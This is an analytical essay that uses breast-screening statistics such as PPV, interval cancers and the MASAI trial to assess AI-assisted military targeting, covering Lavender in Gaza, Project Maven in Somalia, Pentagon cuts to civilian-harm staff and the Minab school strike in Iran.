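If a treatment does nine times as much good to the sick as harm to the healthy, doctors should give it to anyone whose chance of being ill is above 10%. If the good and the harm are equal, the threshold is 50%.

When a further test is available, a doctor can use two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor leaves the patient alone if the probability is below the lower threshold, treats without more testing if it is above the upper one, and tests if it is in between. A flagged woman with a 5% chance of cancer is in the middle range, because a biopsy does little harm compared with a missed cancer, whereas an operation on a healthy breast does a lot of harm.

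On a target list, p is the probability that a man is a fighter, the benefit is the military value of killing him if he is, and the harm is his death if he isn't. The woman at the clinic receives both the benefit and the harm, but in an attack the harm falls on someone else and the attacker decides how much each counts. If a fair observer counts the harm as nine times the benefit, the threshold is 90%. The formula can be used with any values, so an attacker who counts the harm to the other side's civilians at a tenth of that gets a threshold of 0.9 / 1.9, or about 47%, and can bomb a man who is more likely to be a civilian than a fighter.

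Bombing a home adds a harm that occurs whether or not the software is right. If "family" stands for the deaths of the other people in the house, the rule becomes

p > (harm + family) / (harm + benefit)

If the family's deaths count for as much as the benefit of killing the target, no probability that he is a fighter is high enough to justify the strike. Allowing 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior fighter therefore makes sense only if his death is worth a great deal or theirs count for very little. One of the officers called these men "garbage targets", so it is hard to believe that the army valued their deaths so highly. The army replied, also in +972 Magazine, that it weighs advantage and expected harm for each target individually.

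B. also said that on days when nobody had a sufficient rating, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The formula does not support this either, because even if idle aircraft make an attack easier to mount, a man with a low rating is no more likely to be a fighter.

Under Additional Protocol I of 1977, an international humanitarian law treaty that binds 174 states but not the United States, anyone whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". A similar presumption protects houses, schools and places of worship. The Pentagon's 2015 law of war manual denied that any such presumption existed, but the 2023 revision adopted one. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt welcomes the change in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023).

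Not every doubt rules out an attack, however. Armies have used phrases such as "reasonable certainty" and "near certainty" without attaching a number to them, and Schmitt thinks a single threshold would be a mistake. In his view, the law tolerates more uncertainty when the target is more valuable, much as a larger benefit lowers the threshold in the clinical rule. By the same reasoning, attacking a junior fighter must require more certainty than attacking a commander. The reported practice in Gaza was the reverse. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that it was worth an officer's time to verify a senior commander, but not a junior militant.

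The law seems to require a minimum probability, which the clinical rule does not. A doctor may reasonably give a safe drug for a dangerous infection that the patient probably does not have. But in 2016, Schmitt and two colleagues argued that the presumption of civilian status must hold at least where "the preponderance of evidence points to civilian status". On that test, a flag with a PPV of 36% cannot justify an attack by itself, because most people with such a flag are civilians. A flag with a PPV of 90% would pass, although a reasonable attacker might still want to know more. The legal result can therefore depend on whether the 90% reported to a commander is the PPV or another measure of accuracy.

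Some lawyers distrust this whole way of reasoning. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (2026) traces the habit of quantifying such decisions from the Vietnam War to AI, and warns that computational models can displace the judgement in context that proportionality requires. In *Deciding with AI Systems* (Articles of War, 2025), Greipl worries that users will forget how far a system's probabilistic logic differs from the normative reasoning expected in law. A rating measures how closely a man resembles known fighters, but the legal question is whether he is one. My only reservation is that an army working through tens of thousands of names is already accepting an error rate, and it doesn't protect anyone by leaving that rate uncalculated.

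A presumption also needs people with the authority to insist on it. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) accuses Pete Hegseth of deliberately weakening such protections by replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolishing teams that worked to limit civilian harm.

### When a second check adds something

Wolf considers a precaution feasible, and therefore required, when its humanitarian benefit outweighs the military disadvantage, so the duty to check a target list is stronger when the list contains more errors. How much a check helps depends on whether the checker's mistakes are independent of the software's.

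The table continues the invented example of 30,000 fighters among 500,000 men. Each independent check passes 90% of the fighters and 10% of the other men who reach it.

| Checks after the software's flag | Fighters left on the list | Other men left on the list | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27,000 | 47,000 | 36% |
| One independent check | 24,300 | 4,700 | 84% |
| Two independent checks | 21,870 | 470 | 98% |
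| One check that shares half of the software's false alarms | 24,300 | 25,850 | 48% |
| One check that repeats the software's reasoning on the same data | 27,000 | 47,000 | 36% |

In the fourth row, the software flagged half of the 47,000 men because of false entries, such as a phone registered to the wrong person. The checker reads the same entries and believes them, so all 23,500 of these men stay on the list, along with a tenth of the others. In the last row, an officer may remove nobody even after spending an hour carefully retracing the software's steps.

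Checks also have a military drawback, because applying two of them removes more than 5,000 real fighters from the list. But each independent check that an army drops leaves ten times as many wrong men on it. One of the Post's sources thought that halving the intelligence work at the start of the war was "okay, because it's war", and objected only that soldiers then sometimes skipped all of it. If the two pieces of human intelligence were even roughly independent, dropping one cut the protection by far more than half.

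There might have been enough staff to check every name. The Post describes a target factory with about 300 soldiers working around the clock. If they had divided the 37,000 names equally and spent an hour on each, the work would have taken about ten days of twelve-hour shifts. This is a rough estimate, because the soldiers also had buildings to vet and not all of them were analysts.

Medicine also has checks that tend to fail together. Two radiologists who read the same mammogram may disagree about a visible mass, but both will miss a cancer that the image does not show.

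Wolf distinguishes between an officer who reviews the software's own data to judge whether the result seems right and one who checks a feature the software has not used. Checking that a target is male is the second kind of review. It removes women whom Lavender flagged by mistake but does not catch men flagged by mistake. B. also mentioned recognising men by their voices. If the voice came from the flagged phone, this check would catch a militant's wife who now had the phone but pass his brother, and B. had named phones handed to other men as the most common source of error.

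Soldiers also used facial recognition to compare photographs of people in their homes with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, according to the Post's source. But a match shows only that a person is in the database, and some soldiers worried that nobody was checking whether the person was still an active Hamas member.

Even an officer who wants a second source may not be able to tell whether a report is one. Former officials told the Post that reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, and one doubted that the people who wrote the reports always knew. A commander who sees a name on Lavender's list and again in an intelligence report could easily think that two sources agree, when the name in the report came from the list.

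## How anyone finds out whether the recommendation was right

Calculating an error rate requires ground truth, a later or independent finding that shows whether a recommendation was right. Doctors usually get it, though sometimes only after years. In war it often never comes, and when it does, it tends to come from the side that carried out the attack. For Lavender, intelligence staff checked a few hundred names by hand, and their conclusions were treated as the right answers. Nobody has published later evidence on whether those men were fighters.

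### Biopsies and waiting

If radiologists agree with the software that a patch on a mammogram is suspicious, a biopsy usually shows whether it is cancer. Women with a clear result don't have biopsies, so a clinic that relied on biopsies alone would not find out about the cancers it had missed.

Cancers that breast screening misses turn up later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled round. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes them as typically more aggressive than other breast cancers, and their frequency as a central measure of how well a screening test works. Researchers can count them just by waiting and keeping good records.

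Some interval cancers are not a reader's mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) went back to the scans of 119 women in a Swiss programme who had later had an interval cancer. Radiologists found visible signs of cancer in the scans of 37 women (31%) and none in those of the other 82. The 31% may overstate how many cancers could have been spotted at screening, because every scan came from a woman who turned out to have cancer, which gave the radiologists reason to look harder.

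Including the cancers that screening missed can change whether software appears to have improved. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares an older and a newer version of the same mammography model. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers caught at screening, up from 87.1%. It did no better on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, giving 44.5% of them the highest score compared with 45.0% for the older version. A test that used only the cancers radiologists had already found would therefore have shown a clear improvement.

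Researchers can also look for missed cases instead of waiting for them to emerge. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial, in which researchers invited women whose mammograms were negative but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. They randomly split those who accepted into two groups and gave one group an MRI, which is a better test than a mammogram.

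### The MASAI trial

Accurate software doesn't necessarily improve care, since doctors may ignore it when it is right or follow it when it is wrong. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) therefore wants researchers to measure how clinicians perform with and without the tool. MASAI, the Swedish trial in which only exams with a Transpara score of 10 got a second reader, made this comparison for breast screening.

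Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every exam. In the AI group, the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. The researchers followed the women for two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The table combines them with the detection rates from an earlier analysis, which Sánchez summarises.

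| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main question was whether AI-supported reading was safe enough to replace the standard method, and the researchers had decided beforehand to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported reading passed narrowly, because the upper end of that interval was just below the 20% limit. The interval also includes no difference, so Lund University's headline about fewer missed cancers matches the count (82 with AI against 93 without) but overstates the statistical evidence.

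The sensitivity figures are firmer, and a reader can reproduce them. For the AI group, dividing the cancers found at screening by all known cancers gives 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Most of the gain comes from the extra cancers found at screening, about 1.4 per 1,000 women, and little from the drop in interval cancers, about 0.2 per 1,000. So most of the extra cancers would not have appeared within two years. Some would presumably have been found at the next screening round, when they were harder to treat. Others might never have harmed the woman. Doctors call finding such cancers overdiagnosis, and counting them as successes overstates the benefit. Sánchez points out that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

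Still, radiologists using the AI did 44% less reading, raised no more false alarms and showed no sign of missing more cancers. The trial could show this because it assigned women to the AI at random and followed up all of them, flagged or not. No published study of a targeting system has done either.

### What a crater shows

Analysts can see in images taken after an attack that a roof has collapsed or a launcher has burned, but they can seldom see what a building was for. Suppose the army in Airwars' fictional account bombs the disused community centre. The analysts learn something about the target if stored rockets blow up. But if the building just falls down, they learn only that the bomb worked, because the rubble looks much the same whether the trucks had brought rifles or flour.

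Whether the recommendation was right doesn't settle whether the attack was lawful. Commanders are legally required to judge on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so an attack can be lawful even if it kills the wrong people, or unlawful even if the person killed was a fighter. Investigators therefore need to know what the target really was to evaluate the software, and also what the screen showed to judge the commander.

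The US bombing of Yemen's Ras Isa port in April 2025 shows the gap between confirming a hit and knowing whether the target was rightly chosen. US forces were then fighting the Houthis, an Iranian-backed group that was attacking ships in the Red Sea. Central Command said it had acted to eliminate a source of Houthi fuel, according to Associated Press' *U.S. airstrikes killed over 150 civilians in Yemen* (2026), and footage of burning tanker trucks would have confirmed a hit. The Pentagon later accepted that the attack had killed 80 civilians. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) notes that most of the dead worked at the port, and Human Rights Watch called the attack an apparent war crime.

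When the target is a person, the side that carried out the strike often decides afterwards who the dead were. The Intercept (2019) describes a case in Somalia in which the US military classed one of the dead as a terrorist although the person was apparently not even "associated with al Shabaab", the Islamist group it was fighting. The military cited "circumstantial factors" without saying what they were. It has a reason to be sceptical of outside claims, because an armed group gains from passing off its dead as civilians. But the military also gains when dead civilians are counted as fighters, and it holds most of the evidence.

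Whether a recommendation counts as right can also depend on the rules in force. According to The Nation, before 2017 US forces could attack a member of al-Shabaab only if the person also threatened the United States, but afterwards membership was enough. Experts told The Intercept (2020) that looser standards like this could lead the military to count more civilians as combatants. After such a change, the official accuracy of targeting software could rise even if it nominated the same people as before.

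### A correct detection at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. A farm labourer named Barakat was three hundred metres away, on his way home from an olive press with two friends. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), recounts that most US surveillance was pointed at the compound and that Maven's software detected a vehicle human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed both friends, blew off Barakat's right arm and partly disabled his left hand.

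The detector was right that there was a vehicle, and a test of object recognition would count this as a case where it outperformed people. If Barakat's account is true, the fatal error was the next inference, that whoever was in the vehicle was hostile. Shabibi does not report that the software made that inference, so the case is weak evidence against the detector and better evidence that a good detector can lead to a bad decision.

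The US military rejected Barakat's claim. After an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, it opened a second review but never released the results. The public learned of Maven's role in the strike only in 2026, from Katrina Manson's book. The Barisha strike is not officially an error, so anyone who judged Maven by official findings could not count it as one.

### The targets nobody strikes

Armies learn least about the nominations they turn down. If an officer dismisses a flagged building, nobody bombs it or inspects the site afterward, and the army may never learn whether the flag was correct. Buildings that the software never flagged get even less attention. Some misses do come to light, for instance when someone fires rockets from an unflagged barn, but when an officer spares a wrongly flagged house, no such event exposes the software's error.

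The decision itself determines in which cases anyone learns whether the recommendation was right. Statisticians call this selective feedback. Such data can establish little. Suppose software flags 1,000 buildings as weapons stores, and officers approve 400 for attack and dismiss 600. Investigators can later find out what only 100 of the 400 were used for, and 90 of those 100 held weapons.

The 90% accuracy that a spokesman could claim covers only the 100 bombed buildings whose contents are known. Nobody knows what was in the other 300, so the true share of weapons stores among the 400 could be anywhere from 22.5% (90/400) to 97.5% (390/400). For all 1,000 flagged buildings, that share, the positive predictive value, could be anywhere from 9% to 99%. Nobody can calculate the sensitivity without knowing how many unflagged buildings held weapons. Narrowing these ranges requires assuming that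 the 100 known cases resemble the rest. They probably don't, because investigators go where a family has complained, where a journalist can travel, or where a secondary explosion made the answer obvious.

Screening would have the same problem if it checked only the patients sent for biopsy. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next one is due, solve much of it. An untreated cancer eventually causes symptoms, whoever read the scan. In targeting, no similar later event shows that someone who was never attacked was a civilian.

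Selective feedback does more damage when engineers use the results to retrain a model. In the earlier example, a militant gives his phone to his brother. If the software flags the brother and an attack kills him, the army may record a dead fighter. If that record goes into the training data, the next version learns to treat men with the brother's habits as fighters and gives more of them high scores. A test against the same records would then make the model appear more accurate. It is not publicly known whether any army retrains its software this way. Models that recognise objects carry less of this risk, because a person can label a tank from an image whether or not it is ever attacked.

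### Somalia before and after Maven

Because so little is known about individual strikes, outsiders have tried comparing whole periods. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) does this for Somalia. It is the version of the investigation that The Intercept published with Airwars on 18 November 2026. Project Maven's computer vision arrived in December 2017 at the Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed. Airwars has records of alleged US strikes in the country going back to 2007, so it could compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The first three rows of the table and the last come from the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026); the fourth was calculated by division.

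| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Maven's computer vision in Somalia | No | Yes |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike, at least | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher rate for the other 19. One would expect more strikes from software meant to find more targets faster, as Shabibi argues, but also from a government that had decided to fight harder.

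The change in the rate could easily be chance, because the numbers are small. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. The individual entries are also uncertain. For 4 October 2018, Airwars (2018) lists an alleged drone strike in the town of El Adde that injured three to five civilians. The entry rests on a single source, more than one party may have been responsible, and Airwars grades the harm as "contested".

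Even a solid difference could not show that Maven caused it. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes and the harm from each one. The table could look the same even if Maven had made every strike somewhat safer, because the looser rules could have offset the improvement.

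Airwars' records might make it possible to partly separate Maven's effect from that of the rule change. The rules changed about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes strikes under both the old and new rules. Comparing only those nine months with the two years after Maven arrived would hold the main rule change roughly constant, but it would leave few strikes to count. The larger problem would remain, because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used AI, and Maven's presence at an airbase doesn't mean that it contributed to a given strike. Shabibi concedes that conclusions about AI's role are "nigh impossible" to draw from a large enough sample.

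The investigation found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, a more modest finding than the causal one the title of the Intercept version suggests. The finding is a fair reply to people who claim that Maven did either. Palantir told the investigators that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but gave no figures that would test this. Manson's book gives one reason for doubt, reporting that the first models detected objects with under 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times under 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since Maven's models first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

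### Who counts the dead

The United States is one of very few countries whose military publishes a count of the civilians it has killed. Congress has required an annual report since 2018. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, a programme the Pentagon launched in 2022 to map where civilians were and analyse the risks to them before an attack. The programme placed staff in the regional commands and, in 2023, set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to support them.

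Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of this in 2025. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that he first asked the top commanders to choose between cutting 65% of the staff, keeping a small office in Washington, and closing the programme. Nine picked the first option, which preserved the most, and two refused all three. Central Command wanted to keep its full team of 16. It warned in a memo that cuts would make US operations less efficient through "an increased risk of target misidentification", which was a military argument as much as a humanitarian one because hitting the wrong building also wastes a bomb.

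The cuts went ahead, and Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that they reduced Central Command's team from 10 people to one. Reported starting figures differ, but either way little of the team was left at the headquarters that would run the war with Iran. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports from an unreleased Pentagon document that the Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine and gave up a database of civilian harm. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the school strike in Minab.

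The center has also been developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments, which could help nine people read more reports. But an assistant that works only from the military's own files would repeat whatever the targeting staff had believed, so it would not be an independent check.

Official counts can still identify civilian harm. In its report for 2025, the Pentagon attributed 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries to three strikes in Yemen. It used intelligence, imagery and open sources to judge that the strikes "more likely than not" harmed civilians. The count for 2024 was two killed and two injured, according to Dunya News' *US strikes in Yemen killed 153 civilians, wounded 243 in 2025* (2026).

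Airwars found at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents during the same seven-week campaign. Where Airwars and the Pentagon counted the same strike, their figures nearly agreed. The Pentagon accepted 80 deaths at the port, compared with Airwars' minimum of 84, and five in a strike in Sanaa, compared with Airwars' initial three or four. The third strike the Pentagon accepted hit a detention centre and killed 68. The two counts differ mainly in the number of incidents, which is three for the Pentagon and at least 30 for Airwars. Airwars had referred all three accepted incidents to the military, so the official count for Yemen includes no incident that an outside group had not already reported.

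A "more likely than not" standard is reasonable for admitting responsibility but a poor basis for an error rate. Incidents the military knows little about will tend to fall short of it, and they then look the same in the total as strikes that harmed nobody. *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (CBS News, 2026) notes that the Pentagon's report also leaves out everyone who died in US attacks on alleged drug boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) quotes a government official who called the report "sickening".

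Outside groups can't fill the gap by themselves. When Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian deaths to Southern Command, which runs the boat strikes, the command replied that it had no infrastructure to handle such reports. In 2025, Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, so anyone who repeats Shabibi's comparison for recent strikes will have less information. Africa Command had carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by 1 December, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

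Some of this may change, since in August 2026 the Pentagon was considering partly restoring the programme. But a month later it sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of the multinational group on civilian protection that the United States had co-founded (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

### Data that could settle it

In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the ICRC argues that decision support systems may help to reduce civilian harm if armed forces design and use them well. Software could track where civilians are and alert troops to them, recognise protective emblems such as a red cross, or help planners choose a weapon that does less damage to the surroundings. The ICRC cites no measured reduction in harm, and it warns that reliable data are extremely hard to get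 in war.

Forecasts of civilian casualties would be among the easier things to test. Some armed forces already use software to make these forecasts before an attack. If the software forecasts two civilian deaths for each of 100 strikes, and its forecasts are accurate, the strikes will kill about 200 civilians in total. If independent investigators count 600, the software has been underestimating the deaths. The investigators would have to examine all 100 sites or a random sample, not just the sites that drew complaints.

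To test target nominations, the army would have to record before every strike whether software flagged the target, which version did so and with what score, so that nobody could adjust the record later. It could keep the record secret for years and still let a cleared inspector compare it with the outcome. To learn about targets that the software missed or officers wrongly dismissed, the army could take an approach like the MRI trial's and send extra surveillance to a random sample of places that the software had not flagged or an officer had rejected.

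Finding out whether a tool reduces harm also requires a comparison. An army should not choose targets at random, but if it introduces software over several months, it could draw lots to decide which headquarters gets it first. Hospitals run trials this way, including a trial of stroke-care software that Sánchez reviews. The army would then compare total civilian deaths as well as deaths per strike, because a tool that cuts deaths per strike by a quarter but doubles the number of strikes raises the total by half. It would also need a lasting record of which strikes harmed civilians, which is roughly what the abandoned database was meant to provide.

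## When the stored record is out of date: the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in the country's south-east. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A preliminary US military inquiry found American forces responsible. The missiles apparently hit the building that officers had chosen. The mistake was in a US database, which still listed the building as part of the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door, although the two had been separate for about ten years.

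The Pentagon has not published its findings, so most of what the public knows comes from satellite images and unnamed officials. Iran shut down the internet when the war began, and Amnesty International UK could not speak directly to witnesses or the victims' families.

### From naval base to school

In 2013 the school building stood inside the base. The New York Times (2026) compared satellite images and found that a fence separated the building from the base by 2016. The watchtowers near the building were removed, three public entrances were added, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the dividing wall to 2015 and notes that a play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. The school had a website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation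 cited by Air Force Times.

The school had ties to the Guard. AP describes it as one of more than 30 schools of the same name for children whose families were close to the Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils were the children of officers at the base, while others came from ordinary local families. These ties did not make the school a military objective, but they could mislead an analyst who checked whom the building was connected with and not what it was used for.

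### A note outside the database

An analyst noticed the change in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. The analyst recorded it in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. A US official similarly told AP that one analyst identified the building as a school about seven years before the strike, but that the discovery did not spread far enough between agencies. Analysts reviewed the building more than once, but nobody updated its entry.

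The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both. Every location in its target database has a number and an agency responsible for keeping the information current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the agency responsible for the Minab building was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command's own intelligence staff.

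Neither had a strong reason to look. The agency had long given Iran's navy a lower priority than Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. A former senior defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that analysts may not review a listed target again until someone considers attacking it. For a minor site, the check just before a strike can therefore be the first in years.

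Checking the no-strike list might have revealed the error, but the list was out of date too. Wes Bryant, who had worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told AP that this was widely known there and that the 2025 staff cuts ended the centre's work on updating it.

### Warnings and haste

Before the war, the platform for developing targets contained alerts to verify old intelligence again, according to a July CNN report based on three sources and relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Common Dreams quotes the alerts as saying the information "needed to be re-vetted". Senior commanders bypassed them for what the sources called "expediency".

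*知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a dispatch from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives more details from the CNN report. Pentagon leaders kept pressing officers for targets just before the war and for weeks afterwards. Short of time, analysts first updated the records of mobile targets that most directly threatened US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Some of the lower-priority records were ten years old when the war began. The dispatch also mentions a satellite image from December 2025, two months before the strike, showing people playing in the schoolyard.

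Updating the mobile targets first was a reasonable way to protect American troops, but it left civilians more exposed. A missile aimed at a building that has changed its use can hit the people who are now inside, whereas one aimed at a launcher's old position may well hit empty ground.

Analysts could probably have rechecked the fixed sites. Assuming half an hour per site, rechecking the roughly 1,000 targets of the first day would take 500 hours, or one ten-hour day for 50 analysts. The New York Times reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery, have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the regional commands. A full review takes longer, and the staff had many more sites on their lists, but an analyst could spot a painted sports field just by looking at a recent picture.

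Two further checks should have come before the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing former military officials, that reviewers normally look over planned targets 24 to 48 hours ahead and can request a detailed comparison of old and new images. A second, optional check, called target vetting, tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. The public does not know whether Central Command skipped it.

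It is also unclear how the building was listed in the record. One person told The Washington Post that it was listed as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot in the same area. The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had coded the school building as a military target, and that officers at Central Command used the agency's old data to produce the coordinates.

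### The morning of the strike

28 February was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40. Staff at the school decided to send the children home and telephoned their parents, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. A satellite image from about 10:30 shows the compound undamaged.

The provincial governor said the strike happened at 10:45. But a father whose two sons, aged seven and eight, died in the strike told The Washington Post that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting for them at the front door when the first missile hit. The time is therefore uncertain by more than half an hour.

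Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* estimates that between 170 and 264 pupils were present. AP reported that missiles hit at least five buildings in the wider compound, but it could not establish how many struck the school. A United Nations fact-finding mission later found that two did. The New York Times verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school. The United States is the only country fighting in the war that uses Tomahawks.

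Published death tolls range from just over 150 to 182. The highest is from Iranian state media figures cited in Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's final count, which is at the lower end, as is the figure in Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the UN figures.

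| Who counted | Deaths | Breakdown | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as quoted in July | 182 | 168 children, 14 adults | Cohen |
| Iranian officials, March | At least 175 | Most of them children | The New York Times |
| Iranian state media, soon after the strike | 168 | None given | AP |
| Information received by the UN, July | At least 168 | Not a final count | EconoTimes |
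| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 157 named: 123 children, 34 adults | AP |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | Includes 123 children | EconoTimes |
| Minab prosecutor | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, 7 parents, 2 other adults, an unborn child | Crust News |
| Amnesty International | More than 150 | Includes 120 children | Amnesty International USA |

Airwars' range is the most reliable because the group spent months identifying the dead by name. The figure of 182 is probably a mistake. It includes only 14 adults, but Airwars named 26 members of the school's staff alone. State media had earlier given 168 as the total death toll, and someone may have mistaken that for the number of children. The UN mission's figures exactly match Airwars' count of named victims, so the two counts may not be independent.

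### Accounts of what AI did

People suspected AI at once because the Maven Smart System was known to be in use. On 11 March, The New York Times reported that investigators had considered whether AI models or other software were to blame. Officials briefed on the inquiry thought this unlikely and saw a common human error instead, but they stressed that the findings were preliminary, as the strike had happened less than two weeks earlier. The Washington Post reported the same day that Maven had suggested targets for the campaign, ranked them and supplied coordinates. Its sources did not know whether Maven had done this for the school. A former senior defence official said he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list.

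A week later, Albergotti reported in Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame. The sources were former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign, and much of what they said was about how the military normally compiles its lists of fixed targets. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer comparison of images or a simple internet search could have exposed it. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. This is a good argument that software could have prevented the strike, but it is not evidence of what the software in use did.

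The reports about the 2019 note and the bypassed warnings also blamed people, but contradicted part of the Semafor account. Albergotti had written that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. CNN's sources said the databases did give them reason to doubt it. These sources knew about the databases and commanders' decisions, but revealed little about Maven.

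In September, Bloomberg became the first to connect Maven with this target, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary, military records still labelled the school as a Guard facility, Maven then included it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day, and some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to the staff cuts. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) adds a compressed timetable to the failures the review identified. Bloomberg's sources were better placed than Semafor's to know what happened, but they were anonymous and chose what to disclose, and outsiders cannot examine the evidence that staff placed too much confidence in Maven.

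On 23 October, David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believed that AI had helped with the targeting and that a human had made the final decision. He did not claim to have seen the inquiry. His view is consistent with the report by Bloomberg, which did not suggest that software ordered the attack.

The different accounts are mostly compatible. Analysts left a wrong entry in a database, Maven turned it into a recommendation, and an officer approved the recommendation. It is unclear whether planners without Maven would have attacked the school anyway. The former official's remark suggests they might have, and the Guard's navy was a top target in this war. But CSIS credits Maven with helping to raise the number of first-day targets tenfold. Without that increase, the list would have held only about 100 targets and might not have included a building whose record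 nobody had thought worth updating.

Maven's records could narrow this down by showing how highly it ranked the site, what officers saw on the screen and how long they spent on it. The public also doesn't know whether the warning in the source databases appeared in Maven next to the recommendation. If it didn't, the officer who approved the strike may not have seen a warning that the analysts had.

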